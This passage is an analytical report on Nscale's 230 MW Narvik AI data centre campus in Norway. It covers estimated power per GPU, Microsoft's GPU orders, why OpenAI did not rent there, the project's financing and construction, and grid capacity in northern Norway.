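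Nscale has not published the power needs of either batch, but they can be estimated from its other sites. The best comparisons for the GB300s are Texas and Loughton, where Nscale's figures work out to 2.2 to 2.3 kilowatts per GPU.

For the Rubin GPUs there are two similar cases. At Sines, Nscale is investing in a second building of 200 MW as part of its agreement for more than 66,000 Rubin GPUs, which works out to 3.0 kilowatts each. The Next Web's *Nscale signs 1.35GW Microsoft LOI for a West Virginia AI campus* (2026) gives 1.35 gigawatts for about 430,000 GPUs, or 3.1 kilowatts each. Applied to Narvik, these ratios give the following estimates:

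| Microsoft's order | Power per GPU | Estimated power at Narvik | Share of 230 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52,000 GB300 | 2.2–2.3 kW | 113–120 MW | 49–52% |
| 30,000 Rubin | 3.0–3.1 kW | 91–94 MW | 40–41% |
| Both | | 204–214 MW | 89–93% |

The GB300s would use about half of Narvik's planned power and the Rubin GPUs about two-fifths, so Microsoft has rented roughly nine-tenths of it. However, Microsoft has ordered only 82 percent of the planned number of GPUs.

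The remaining 16 to 26 MW would power another 5,000 to 9,000 Rubin GPUs. Nscale may be keeping some of it in reserve. Its "more than 30,000" GPUs could also mean several thousand more than that, or the Rubin systems may need more power at Narvik than the other sites suggest. If Nscale has set aside half the campus for them, that comes to 3.8 kilowatts per GPU.

Some evidence suggests that Nscale plans to build the site in two halves. The loan it announced in May included an option to borrow another $790 million for "a further 115MW expansion", which is half of the site's 230 MW. OpenAI wanted the same share, according to CNBC's source.

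All of this depends on how Nscale counts megawatts. At the ratios for the first building at Sines and for Keflavik, the GB300s at Narvik could need between 83 and 170 MW. The higher figure is hard to believe because it would leave too little power for the Rubin GPUs that Nscale has since promised. Texas and Loughton are better guides because they are larger, use the same chips for the same customer, and have figures from the same announcement as the 52,000 for Narvik. The two Rubin ratios are also close to each other, but Nscale may have used one rule of thumb for both sites, in which case the second ratio adds little evidence.

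The calculation also assumes that Microsoft's first batch still consists of GB300s. Nscale told customers in March that Vera Rubin systems for Microsoft were coming to Norway, so it may have agreed to replace some of the GB300s with newer chips.

The evidence is against a full replacement. Nscale said in April that the campus would "add" the Rubin GPUs, and it described Microsoft's orders at Sines similarly, saying the new agreement there "builds on" the deployment of more than 12,600 Blackwell Ultra GPUs. On November 5, 2026, Nscale corrected a statement about Texas in its October 2025 announcement but left the passage about 52,000 GB300s at Narvik unchanged. This is weaker evidence, because a company correcting one error in an old press release won't necessarily update the rest.

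Microsoft was to receive its first computing at Narvik in 2026, but Nscale did not switch on its first Vera Rubin servers anywhere until November of that year. Nscale did not name the site, according to Telecompaper's *Nscale marks launch of first servers with Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 system*. Any GPUs that Microsoft was using at Narvik before November must have been from an older generation.

Power is also an obstacle. At the same power per GPU as Sines and West Virginia, 82,000 Rubin GPUs would need about 250 MW, more than the campus is due to have. Nscale could still swap part of the first batch without exceeding 230 MW, but it has not announced plans to do so.

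## Why OpenAI did not sign and Microsoft did

OpenAI said it did not rent from Nscale because it had already promised Microsoft a great deal of money. In April 2026 it said that computing in Norway bought through Azure would count toward that commitment, and the news site Parameter quoted a company representative as saying this "makes more financial sense". This explanation is plausible but probably incomplete, because OpenAI was also trying to limit its new commitments that spring, and Nscale had its own reasons to prefer Microsoft.

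### The Azure commitment

The commitment dates from October 28, 2025, three months after the Stargate Norway announcement. OpenAI (2025) said it had "contracted to purchase an incremental $250B of Azure services", on top of what it had already agreed to buy. In the same agreement, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, which had given it the first chance to supply OpenAI's computing. This left OpenAI freer to sign with a company like Nscale, but the Azure commitment gave it a strong reason not to.

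A simplified example shows why. Suppose a company has promised to spend at least $100 million with a cloud provider over five years but expects to need only $80 million worth of services. It then wants a cluster of GPUs, which a neocloud offers for $15 million and the cloud provider for $18 million. If it chooses the neocloud, it pays the $100 million minimum plus $15 million, or $115 million in total. If it chooses the cloud provider, its purchases there come to $98 million, still below the minimum, so it pays $100 million in total, $15 million less than with the neocloud, even though the cluster itself is more expensive.

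The saving disappears if the company would have spent the full $100 million anyway, because it would then pay $115 million in total with the neocloud and $118 million with the cloud provider. So the reasoning works best if OpenAI might otherwise struggle to use up its $250 billion.

OpenAI has not published how much of the commitment it expects to use, or what it would owe if it fell short. Microsoft's annual filing recorded $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, including a share of OpenAI's revenue as well as its cloud bills, according to Prior (2026), in *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*. Mark Moerdler, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, estimates that OpenAI's large computing contracts usually run for five to eight years, as reported by 杨 (2026), in *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*. Spending $250 billion over that period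 would average $31 billion to $50 billion a year.

OpenAI therefore must buy much more from Azure than it did that year. It may well do so, since providers deliver this capacity in stages and Moerdler expects OpenAI's annual spending to peak only in 2031. But in April 2026 it had plenty of room under the commitment, and Narvik would use little of it. Microsoft's first Narvik contract, for 52,000 GPUs, is worth $6.2 billion, about 2.5 percent of the $250 billion commitment. The additional order for 30,000 Rubin GPUs is probably worth about the same.

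OpenAI gives up some control by going through Microsoft. A direct customer can negotiate the hardware, delivery dates and compensation for delays, and hold Nscale to them, whereas an Azure customer has to rely on Microsoft for all of this. Microsoft also decides who gets scarce chips. According to *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN* (Stanciuc, 2026), by July 2026 it was supplying its own AI assistant, Copilot, ahead of Azure customers. OpenAI may have better protection than an ordinary customer, but neither company has published such terms.

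OpenAI may also pay more, because Microsoft has to cover its rent to Nscale and would normally want a profit. But GPU rents rose sharply between October 2025 and April 2026. If the Azure contract fixed OpenAI's prices before the increase, renting from Microsoft could be cheaper than signing a new contract with Nscale. OpenAI's announcement also doesn't tie the $250 billion to a particular site, so OpenAI can presumably spend it wherever Microsoft has capacity.

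### Was OpenAI cutting back?

Much of the coverage in April treated Narvik as part of a retreat by OpenAI, which Techzine called "notably cautious in 2026". The main evidence was a fall in OpenAI's planned spending from $1.4 trillion to $600 billion. The Decoder, an AI news site, wrote that the promise had "shrunk".

According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had earlier said it was committed to spending more than $1.4 trillion on AI infrastructure "in the coming years", with no end date. In February 2026 it was telling investors that it planned to spend about $600 billion by 2030. The two figures cover different periods and may also count different things, since a commitment to infrastructure could include buildings and power plants that do not appear in a computing budget.

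Moerdler estimates that if all of OpenAI's disclosed computing deals go ahead on schedule, they will cost $614 billion by 2030 and another $184 billion in 2031 alone. The end date therefore matters a great deal, since the total would reach about $800 billion only a year after the investor plan ends. OpenAI may also have dropped or postponed some projects, but subtracting $600 billion from $1.4 trillion greatly overstates the cut.

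OpenAI's planned spending on computing also grew again within months. In July, Hess (2026) gave a reported figure of $750 billion in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, cited $856 billion, which the Financial Times had found in a company presentation. Stan warns that part of the increase could come from a broader definition, because the presentation covers "infrastructure" as well as computing power.

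| Amount | When it became public | What it covers | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than $1.4 trillion | Before February 2026 | Commitments to AI infrastructure | "The coming years" |
| About $600 billion | February 2026 | Computing | By 2030 |
| $750 billion | July 2026 | Computing | By 2030 |
| About $856 billion | September 2026 | Computing power and infrastructure | 2026 to 2030 |
| $614 billion | November 2026 | Disclosed computing deals (Bernstein's estimate) | By 2030 |

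The Narvik talks ended while OpenAI's published plan was at its lowest. Tom's Hardware, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI was missing important revenue targets and that its finance chief did not see how the company could afford the infrastructure spending it had promised.

OpenAI could have afforded to rent half of Narvik, however. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment on February 27, of which Amazon was to provide $50 billion and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each. The round closed in March at $122 billion, according to Quartz. The Narvik contract would have cost perhaps 5 percent of that, spread over several years.

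OpenAI was also still signing new computing deals. It announced deals with Amazon and Nvidia alongside the investment, and Bernstein puts its Amazon agreement at about $138 billion. If OpenAI had simply wanted to use up its Azure commitment first, it would hardly have taken on another more than half as large. But Amazon was investing $50 billion in OpenAI, and Nscale had nothing comparable to offer.

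OpenAI builds very little itself. Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* that the company had no debt and spent only $46 million a quarter on buildings, equipment and other long-lived assets. Its partners pay for the data centers, and its main financial exposure is its promises to pay them later. Renting from Nscale would have added several billion dollars to those promises shortly before a planned stock market listing, while buying through Azure might add nothing.

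So OpenAI's stated reason is compatible with some cutting back. It still wanted computing in Norway, by its own account, but it had become more selective about new commitments.

### Stargate UK and Abilene

OpenAI turned down capacity in two other places that spring. On April 9, five days before Nscale announced Microsoft's order, OpenAI paused Stargate UK, a project with Nscale and Nvidia. It had planned to use up to 8,000 GPUs there at first and possibly 31,000 later. The project had been part of a UK-US technology deal in September 2025, according to Mobile Europe. OpenAI blamed energy prices and the regulatory environment in Britain for the pause.

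The British and Norwegian projects both relied on Nscale, and in both a much larger company took the capacity. ITPro, citing Bloomberg, reported that Google would rent the space in London. OpenAI had put its British plans on hold but said its Norwegian ones were going ahead. The stated reasons for the pause apply less well to northern Norway, where electricity is cheaper, and OpenAI wouldn't tell ITPro whether it had similar concerns there.

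Energy prices may not fully explain the British pause either. A GB300 at Nscale's large sites needs about 2.3 kilowatts, so electricity that costs an extra 10 cents per kilowatt-hour adds about 23 cents to an hour of GPU time. That is 8 percent of the $2.72 that Microsoft pays at Narvik under its first contract. It would matter in a business with thin margins, but it didn't keep Google away. (Google may of course have more use for computing in Britain than OpenAI did.)

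The other case is Abilene, Texas, the site of the largest Stargate campus. The developer Crusoe was building eight data center buildings there for OpenAI and its cloud partner Oracle, and had finished two by March 2026. Oracle and OpenAI dropped a plan to expand the campus further after talks dragged on over "financing and OpenAI's changing needs", according to Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026). Sachin Katti, OpenAI's head of compute infrastructure, wrote that the company "ultimately chose to put that additional capacity in other locations".

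Microsoft then took the expansion. Crusoe announced on March 27 that it would build two more buildings and a 900 MW power plant for Microsoft (O'Brien, 2026, *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn’t want*). The first building is expected to open in mid-2027, according to w.media's *Microsoft to add 900 MW to AI campus in Abilene, Texas* (2026). The Decoder's *Microsoft snaps up Texas data center that Oracle and OpenAI left behind* gives the expansion's size as roughly 700 MW. The 700 MW may be what the data center can use, and the 900 MW the power plant's output.

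In Abilene, as at Narvik, Microsoft took capacity that OpenAI had considered, for use from 2027. But OpenAI remained a major customer in Abilene and did not announce that it would buy the capacity from Microsoft. Microsoft is leasing a data center in Abilene, while at Narvik it rents GPUs that Nscale has to buy.

Financing could have been an obstacle at Narvik too, because Nscale's lenders would have depended on OpenAI's promise to pay. The presentation that Stan describes projects that OpenAI will spend $278 billion more cash than it takes in from 2026 through 2030, with revenue of about $36 billion in 2026. Microsoft had $15.8 billion of cash left over in the first three months of 2026, even after heavy spending on data centers. Lenders would almost certainly have offered better terms with Microsoft as the customer. No one involved has said that financing ended the talks with OpenAI, but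 if both companies wanted the same half of the campus, Nscale had good reason to choose Microsoft.

### Microsoft's shortage of capacity

When Microsoft expanded its Narvik order, Jon Tinter cited growing demand in Europe but gave no figures. Two weeks later, on Microsoft's quarterly earnings call, chief financial officer Amy Hood said that demand across customer types and regions "continues to exceed available capacity" (Microsoft, 2026). Revenue from Azure and related services was up 40 percent from a year earlier.

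The shortage persisted although Microsoft had added a gigawatt of capacity in three months, more than four times what Nscale plans for the whole Narvik campus. Futurum Group's *Microsoft Q3 FY 2026 Earnings Show Cloud Growth, With Capacity Still Tight* reported that management expected to remain short of capacity through 2026. Hale (2026) reported in *Microsoft forced to turn to AWS to boost GitHub cloud capacity* that Microsoft turned to Amazon's cloud service in June for extra capacity for GitHub, its software development platform.

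The $250 billion Azure commitment gave OpenAI a reason to buy from Microsoft, but it also obliged Microsoft to find more GPUs. At the end of March 2026, Microsoft had $627 billion of signed business that it had not yet delivered, nearly twice as much as a year earlier. Without OpenAI, the increase was 26 percent. If most of OpenAI's commitment was still outstanding, it made up roughly two-fifths of the total.

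Renting from Nscale saved Microsoft the time it would have spent looking for land and a grid connection. Much of the Narvik campus was still unbuilt in April 2026, but Nscale had a site, a plan for its power supply and an existing contract with Microsoft there, so Microsoft could hope to have more GPUs in 2027.

Avoiding the upfront cost was probably less important to Microsoft. Buying and housing the 52,000 GPUs in the first contract would have cost about $6 billion, based on the cost per GPU in the July 2025 budget for Narvik. That is about two and a half weeks of Microsoft's capital spending in the first quarter of 2026, which totaled $31.9 billion. Renting the GPUs costs an average of $1.24 billion a year.

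Renting also limits how long Microsoft is tied to one generation of chips. About two-thirds of its capital spending that quarter went to short-lived equipment, mainly GPUs and other processors. At Narvik, Microsoft can leave the GB300s with Nscale after the five years.

Microsoft's rent has to cover Nscale's profit and interest, and Nscale borrows on worse terms than Microsoft could. Renting may not reduce Microsoft's reported capital spending either, because that figure includes finance leases, which accountants treat much like purchases. Those leases came to $4.7 billion in the quarter, mostly for large data center sites. Microsoft has not disclosed how it accounts for the GPUs at Narvik.

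### Who bears which risks

If construction or borrowing costs more than expected, Nscale earns less, unless the contract allows it to raise the price. If it delivers late, it may lose its customer, as it did at its first British data center in October 2026.

Nscale also bears the risk that the GPUs will be worth little after Microsoft's contract ends. It closely fits Bernstein's description of specialist providers that could come under pressure once computing is no longer scarce, because they depend on expensive financing and continued demand for rentals. Bernstein is less concerned about the largest cloud companies, for which it sees little immediate contract risk.

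If the Narvik agreements are take-or-pay, Microsoft carries the risk that its customers stop buying or that rents elsewhere drop during the contract. Microsoft also depends on Nscale's schedule, and compensation for a delay would not supply the GPUs it had promised its customers.

If OpenAI uses Narvik through Azure, Microsoft also takes on the risk that OpenAI runs out of money, which Nscale's lenders would otherwise have had to consider. Had OpenAI rented directly and then run out of money, Nscale would have lost its income from half the campus. With Microsoft as the tenant, Nscale would still be owed its rent. Microsoft is already exposed to OpenAI in other ways. It owned about 27 percent of the company in March 2026, and according to Prior, OpenAI owed it $6.0 billion at the end of June, equal to a quarter of the year's revenue from OpenAI. But as long as Azure has more demand than capacity,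 Microsoft could rent the same GPUs to someone else, which would be harder for a neocloud with half a campus empty.

### OpenAI at Narvik after April 2026

Microsoft and OpenAI changed their contract again on April 27, 2026, less than two weeks after the Narvik announcement. Microsoft (2026) said it would remain OpenAI's "primary cloud partner" and that OpenAI's products would normally appear first on Azure. But OpenAI could now offer all its products through any cloud provider, and Microsoft's license to OpenAI's technology was no longer exclusive. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a limit.

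The announcement does not mention OpenAI's $250 billion Azure commitment. The commitment seems to have remained in place, because Hood was still including OpenAI's Azure commitments in Microsoft's figures two days later, and Bernstein put the agreement at about $250 billion in November. OpenAI therefore still had a financial reason to get its Norwegian computing from Microsoft.

By early December 2026, neither OpenAI nor Microsoft had announced that OpenAI had reserved or used any capacity at Narvik. On November 23, Teige wrote in *Nvidia's Grip on Nordic AI* (2026) that an Nvidia partner in northern Norway was still preparing to install tens of thousands of processors, so it is very unlikely that OpenAI was already using Narvik on a large scale. OpenAI could start later without any announcement, since cloud companies rarely say which customers use which data centers.

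## Financing and building the campus, May to December 2026

After the April 2026 agreement, Nscale had a customer for about 90% of the power planned at Narvik, but it still had to finish and pay for the buildings. On May 11, it announced a $790 million loan for the site, with commitments from four commercial banks (ABN AMRO, DNB, Nordea and SEB) and the Norwegian state agency Eksfin.

### How the loan works

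In August, *Latham Advises on Nscale’s US$790 Million Norway Data Center Financing* (2026), by Nscale's lawyers Latham & Watkins, described "senior secured project financing" for a 108 MW data center. Senior lenders are repaid before other creditors, and secured lenders can take over agreed assets if the borrower defaults. Project financing is repaid mainly from the income of a single project.

Most of the money, $725 million, is a term loan, which Nscale will repay over a fixed period. The other $65 million is a revolving facility, which Nscale can borrow, repay and borrow again.

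The loan also has an "uncommitted accordion" of up to another $790 million, meant for a further 115 MW. National Technology News' *Nscale raises $790m for AI datacentre buildout in Norway* reported that the accordion "would allow Nscale to double the size of its financing", but "uncommitted" means that no lender has promised this money. If Nscale asks for it, each lender can reassess the project and Nscale's finances, and can refuse. If the lenders agree, Nscale would not have to negotiate an entirely new loan.

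Eksfin (Export Finance Norway) supports exports with loans and guarantees. Computing sold from Narvik to a foreign company is an export, which probably explains why a data center in Norway qualifies. A state lender can often accept longer terms than commercial banks, and its participation reduces the amount the banks must lend. w.media's *Nscale secures US$ 790 Million to Expand Norway AI data center project* (2026) quotes Nscale's Josh Payne listing "sovereign-backed financing through Eksfin" among Narvik's attractions. His phrase suggests a larger state role than Nscale has disclosed. Eksfin is one of five lenders, and Nscale has not published Eksfin's share or mentioned a state guarantee for the other four.

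The Next Web's *Nscale secures $790m financing for Narvik AI data centre* (2026) linked the loan to Microsoft's April agreement. If Nscale repays the $790 million in equal installments over five years at 6 percent interest, about the rate CoreWeave paid when it had Meta's commitment behind it, it will owe roughly $188 million a year. Lenders who want cash flow of 1.3 times that amount would look for $244 million. Without a tenant, the building would earn nothing. If the April agreement is worth about $6.2 billion over five years, Microsoft will pay Nscale about $1.2 billion a year, which must also cover electricity, staff and the cost of the GPUs.

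The real terms may differ a good deal from this example. As The Next Web noted, Nscale did not disclose the loan's length, interest rate or covenants (conditions the borrower must keep meeting). Nscale also did not give a date for the 115 MW expansion.

### What $790 million can pay for

The loan is large enough to pay for most of a 108 MW building but only a small part of the GPUs inside it.

The best public cost estimate comes from a directory of AI data centers that the research group Epoch AI compiles from satellite images and company disclosures. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Narvik Norway* (2026) puts the capital cost at $3.5 billion for 92 MW of computing equipment. The loan would cover 23 percent of that. The estimate appears to be based on the April order, since 92 MW for 30,000 Rubin GPUs is 3.1 kilowatts per GPU, the same ratio as at Nscale's planned West Virginia campus. At the July 2025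 budget of $50 million per megawatt, 108 MW would cost $5.4 billion, and the loan would cover 15 percent.

Neither estimate separates the cost of the buildings from the cost of the chips, but the $790 million loan, which comes to $7.3 million per megawatt, suggests a rough split. If lenders are financing 70 to 80 percent of the buildings' cost, the share they typically finance for GPUs, the buildings cost roughly $1 billion to $1.1 billion. That leaves about $2.4 billion of Epoch AI's total for 30,000 GPUs and the equipment that connects them, or $80,000 per GPU. At that price, the loan would buy fewer than 10,000 GPUs and leave nothing for the buildings.

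Latham & Watkins' wording also suggests that the loan is for the building, which the firm describes as "designed to house next-generation AI GPUs". Nscale was borrowing separately for chips. Its $1.4 billion GPU-backed loan from February was a "delayed draw" one, which lets the borrower take the money in stages, for example as equipment arrives. Nscale mentioned "large-scale hubs in Norway" and smaller clusters elsewhere in Europe as possible uses.

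Even if Nscale spent all of the February loan at Narvik, it would need much more. Buying and housing Microsoft's first 52,000 GPUs would cost about $6 billion at the July 2025 rate, and Epoch AI's estimate for the Rubin order brings the total to $9.5 billion. The two loans add up to $2.2 billion. Nscale can put in some of the $2 billion it raised from investors in March, and it may have received advance payments from Microsoft, but it almost certainly needs further loans against the GPUs. (It was borrowing heavily by the fall: EconoTimes' *Nscale Estimates Revenue at 14 Times Year-Earlier Level in IPO Filing* (2026) put its debt across all sites at $5.52 billion.)

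Local reports have used a much smaller figure. According to Teknisk Ukeblad's *NVE gir Nscale varsel om tvangsmulkt* (2026), the municipality of Narvik put investment in the first phase at about 10 billion kroner, or roughly $1 billion. The partners had budgeted $1 billion for the first 20 MW in July 2025. The municipality was probably repeating that budget, so its figure is a poor guide to what Nscale had spent by September 2026.

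### Hent's three buildings

Hent, a Norwegian contractor owned by the listed company Sentia, is the only builder that has announced contracts at Narvik. Its first job there was a 25 MW data center at Kvandal Nord, the northern part of the site, for which Sentia (2025) announced a "limited notice to proceed" on November 25, 2025. Such a notice lets a contractor start preparatory work before the two sides have agreed on the full contract.

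Hent signed the full engineering, procurement and construction contract for the building and related infrastructure a month later. Sentia (2025) reported on December 23 that work had started and that Hent would finish in 2026.

The contract for the next two buildings took longer to sign. Sentia (2026) announced a limited notice for the buildings, which have a combined capacity of 75 MW, on June 23 and hoped for a full contract before the end of June. It announced the signed contract only on September 2. By then Hent had contracts for three buildings totaling 100 MW, and Sentia (2026) expected the project to be complete during 2027. Sentia did not say whether the first building was still on schedule for 2026.

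Hent has a narrower job in the two newer buildings, covering the civil, structural and architectural work (broadly, the groundwork, frame and outer shell). Other companies will have to install most of the electrical and cooling equipment, and Nscale then has to connect and test thousands of GPUs. If Sentia's 2027 date applies only to Hent's work, Microsoft may have to wait some months longer for the last of its chips.

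### The rest of the 230 MW

Hent's contracts leave 130 MW of the campus unaccounted for, but at least part of that was already under construction.

Epoch AI identified three buildings in a satellite image from May 31, 2026. The cooling on the first looked complete, and work on the cooling of the other two was in progress. At most one of the three buildings is Hent's, because construction of the first began in August 2025, almost four months before Hent's initial agreement, and in May 2026 Hent did not yet have even a preliminary agreement for its second and third buildings. At least one other contractor must therefore have been working on the site, but neither Sentia nor Epoch AI names one.

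The campus will therefore have at least five buildings. It is harder to work out how much power each of them will use, because the published figures describe different things:

| Capacity | What it describes | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 230 MW | The whole campus as planned | Nscale |
| 115 MW | The expansion that the uncommitted $790 million would fund | Nscale |
| 108 MW | The data center that the committed $790 million is for | Latham & Watkins |
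| 100 MW | Hent's three buildings | Sentia |
| 92 MW | Computing equipment that Epoch AI expected by the end of 2026 | Epoch AI |

The simplest reading is that the campus has two halves of about 115 MW each, and that Hent is building the northern half and another contractor the other. In that case, nearly all of the 230 MW would have had a builder by September 2026. But if Hent's first building is one of the three in the satellite image, the overlap would leave more of the campus without a known contractor.

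It is also unclear which half the committed loan pays for. Nscale announced the loan just after the Rubin agreement and before Hent's larger contract, and that timing would fit a loan for the northern buildings. But the buildings in the satellite image were further along, and Sentia called Hent's new contract an "expansion", the word Nscale used for the 115 MW with no committed funding. If both companies meant the same expansion, Nscale would have needed either the lenders' approval for the second $790 million or other funding to pay for it.

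### Why 2026 became 2027

In July 2025 the partners aimed for 100,000 GPUs by the end of 2026. By the following summer, nearly everyone involved gave 2027 as the date. Nscale had promised the Rubin GPUs for 2027, and w.media's *Vattenfall and Nscale sign renewable power deal for Norway AI data center* (2026) reported in May that operations at Kvandal would start that year. Mehammer (2026) also gave 2027 in *Nscale kjøper amerikansk KI-selskap* in July.

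Epoch AI was more optimistic, and in August still expected two buildings to be fully operational by the end of 2026. That is hard to reconcile with the delivery date for the Rubin GPUs, though the buildings could be ready before the chips.

Nscale told National Technology News in May that it had pushed back the date so that it could install the more powerful Vera Rubin chips. It called the delay a "deliberate decision made jointly with Microsoft". If Microsoft agreed to the new schedule, it is less likely to treat the 2027 date as a breach of contract. Nscale's explanation is believable for the 30,000 Rubin GPUs, since it did not switch on its first Vera Rubin servers anywhere until November 2026.

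The wait for Rubin does not explain the whole delay. Microsoft's first order was for GB300s, with deliveries due to start in 2026, and Nscale could have installed those without waiting. Nscale may have agreed with Microsoft to postpone those GPUs or replace some of them, but it has announced neither.

Nscale also could not have finished the full campus in 2026, whatever chips it chose. It did not find a buyer for most of the second half until April, it secured the building loan in May, and Hent signed for 75 MW in September. By the time Microsoft placed its second order, 2027 was probably the earliest realistic date for that part of the campus, and using the newest chips available there made sense.

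Nscale did not control all of the remaining work. According to Digi.no's *Ja til sjøvannskjøling av datasenter i Bjerkvik*, the data center needed a seawater cooling plant before it could start, and local politicians had so far agreed only to a study of one. In September the energy regulator NVE warned that Nscale had begun building without a required analysis of how to use the waste heat. Teknisk Ukeblad reported that NVE wanted the analysis by November 15 and threatened a fine if it was late. NVE did not threaten to stop construction.

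Osgjerd and Strøm (2026), in *Spår børskrasj for KI-sentre som bygges på gigantgjeld*, an article for the broadcaster NRK, include Narvik among Norwegian projects facing delays, technical faults, power problems or official demands. They report a four-month delay at Nscale's Glomfjord site, where leaks and a fire held up the work, but this does not show that Narvik had the same faults.

### Nordscale Operations

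Nscale began preparing to run the campus while crews were still building it. On July 6, 2026, Nscale and the regional energy group Nordkraft announced Nordscale Operations, a company that will manage the data center facilities at Kvandal. Nscale's Norwegian subsidiary owns 51 percent of the company and Nordkraft owns 49 percent.

Nordkraft acquired a share of only the operating company, not of the campus or Microsoft's contracts. It will therefore earn money from running the buildings and bear little of the risk that the GPUs lose value. Nscale keeps a majority of the operating company and, presumably, control of the GPUs and the software that customers use.

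Nordkraft has run power plants for decades and owns the local electricity grid. It had already provided services at the site during construction. Running a data center takes many of the same skills as running a power plant, because staff have to keep electrical equipment, pumps and backup systems working around the clock. Nscale's experience is mostly in computing, and it would otherwise have had to recruit these staff in a thinly populated region.

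Nscale said Nordscale would have its main office on the site, in Bjerkvik, and was hiring for technical and management jobs. It also planned to use outside firms for work such as catering, maintenance and snow removal. The announcement has no target for the number of jobs. Municipalities in the region are among Nordkraft's owners, so local government would receive part of any profit.

Nordscale, a new company, was to "begin operations in 2026". That is not a starting date for the data center, because the company can hire and train people and look after finished buildings well before Microsoft uses any GPUs.

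### What stood at Kvandal in late 2026

In the most recent satellite image that Epoch AI describes, from July 5, 2026, the first building had its cooling in place, and crews were still adding backup generators beside it. At the second building, the concrete pads for the generators were ready but empty. Construction equipment was all around the site. Epoch AI believed that none of the three buildings was operating and estimated the computing power in use at zero.

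Reports from the fall are less detailed. Sentia said on September 2 that construction was under way. On November 5, Digi.no illustrated an article by Seglsten with a photograph of the Narvik site "under utbygging" (under construction), but the caption does not date the picture.

Two months earlier, also in Digi.no, Fenstad had still named OpenAI as a customer. The article's photo caption listed Nscale, OpenAI and Aker as the builders. Later in September, Teknisk Ukeblad, which has the same publisher, used an identical caption for what it labeled an archive photo. Both articles seem to have relied on the 2025 plan. By November, Digi.no was describing the campus as a collaboration with Microsoft "among others". Microsoft is still the only company with an announced contract for GPUs there.

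Nscale's contract figures also suggest that most of Microsoft's GPUs at Narvik were not yet running. The $6.4 billion of active contracts that Dina reported in November covers all of Nscale's sites, and Microsoft's first Narvik contract is worth $6.2 billion. If that whole contract had been active, only about $0.2 billion would have been left for the rest of Nscale's business, including the 12,600 GPUs it was due to start supplying to Microsoft in Portugal early in 2026.

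Nscale had not announced any working GPUs at Narvik by early December. It could have started a small first batch during the fall, since one building had cooling by July and five months is enough time to install some servers.

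## The campus's electricity and the debate in Norway

Northern Norway has plenty of hydropower and few people, so it usually generates more electricity than it uses. The power lines to the south can carry only part of the surplus. Norway has five electricity price areas, and a data center in Narvik pays the northern area's price, which drops below prices in the south when the lines are full.

That price can be low enough to hurt the companies selling the power. Nordkraft, in *Salg av Aker Narvik-aksjer gir tilleggsutbytte for eierne* (2025), wrote that northern prices had been extremely low for a year and left no room for an ordinary dividend. But in late 2026, reservoirs in southern Norway had fallen below the historical range for the season, according to Teige (2026), in *Lite vann setter Sør-Norges kraftberedskap på prøve*, and NVE's director, Kjetil Lund, expected very high prices there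 at times.

Cheap electricity matters less to Nscale than the publicity about Narvik suggests. If power costs 10 øre (about one US cent) less per kilowatt-hour in Narvik than elsewhere, a 230 MW campus running all year saves about 200 million kroner, or $20 million, while Microsoft will probably pay around $2.5 billion a year for its two orders. Nscale has also agreed to buy renewable electricity for the site from Vattenfall, the Swedish state power company, until 2031. Such contracts often fix the price in advance, which would protect Nscale if northern prices rose.

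A grid connection is harder to get than cheap power. By May 2026, Statnett, the state-owned company that runs Norway's main grid, had stopped reserving capacity for large industry in the north (MojaNorwegia, *What’s Next for Electricity in Norway?*, 2026). In August, the power company Troms Kraft warned that the "power crisis" in the north had also become a security issue (Lund-Olsen, *Krafttopp advarer om sårbart strømnett*, 2026). A region can have a power surplus over the year and still lack the lines and substations to supply another large customer on the coldest day of winter. Nscale could build at Narvik because Nordkraft had already reserved the capacity.

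### The 230 MW reservation

Nordkraft started preparing land for data centers near the main grid in 2018. It wanted to attract industry that would use the region's electricity, which was otherwise creating jobs in neighboring countries. In 2019 it applied to build a substation at Skoglund, the industrial site at Kvandal where the campus now stands. The municipal council zoned the land for data centers in April 2021.

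Narvik was already a data center project when Aker joined in 2022. The partners then looked for customers in ammonia and hydrogen before returning to data centers, so describing Narvik as a hydrogen project that changed course is only partly correct. According to BeBeez, Aker's Øyvind Eriksen has said that its subsidiary Aker Horizons explored green ammonia and green steel. BeBeez also mentions an earlier agreement to supply ammonia or hydrogen to the German gas trader VNG.

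Nordkraft's subsidiary Nordkraft Industrinett, not Aker, reserved the 230 MW. Aaktik Digital's *Søknad om anleggskonsesjon for 33 kV kabler og mellomspenningsanlegg* (2025), a license application from the Aker company that was developing the site, describes the reservation as being for "power-intensive industry". That broad purpose probably made it easier to switch from ammonia to computing. Nordkraft finished the site's substation in early 2024.

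Developers who fall behind schedule can lose their reserved grid capacity. Statnett took back 270 MW from an ammonia project in Sauda, in southwestern Norway, because the project was more than two years late, according to Baxtel. The developer gave up on the project after Statnett said that new capacity would have to wait for a grid upgrade expected between 2033 and 2035.

As of October 2025, Nordkraft Industrinett had allotted 130 of its 230 MW to two data centers at Narvik. One was to have 25 MW of computing equipment and the other 75 MW, with the remaining 30 MW for cooling and other needs. NVE (2025) licensed the cables and transformers for both on December 8.

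These figures match Hent's construction contracts, so Hent's 100 MW is almost certainly computing load, and its buildings need 130 MW from the grid. That leaves 100 MW of the reservation for the rest of the campus, not the 130 MW the headline figures suggest. By November 2026, Sævold (2026) was reporting in *Disse nært forestående datasentrene rammes av Statnett-frysen* that the campus had the full 230 MW.

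Statnett does not appear to have granted the further 290 MW the partners hoped for in 2025. The existing substation has two transformers of 121 megavolt-amperes each, just enough for about 230 MW, so a larger campus would need new equipment. Nordkraft Industrinett has applied for a second substation at Skoglund that would connect directly to Norway's 420-kilovolt grid. This may be for the expansion, though Aaktik Digital does not link the two. Statnett has since paused pending applications from data centers to connect at that voltage, according to Enerdata's *Statnett pauses new grid capacity for data centres in Norway* (2026).

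### How much electricity the campus could use

At full power all year, the campus would consume:

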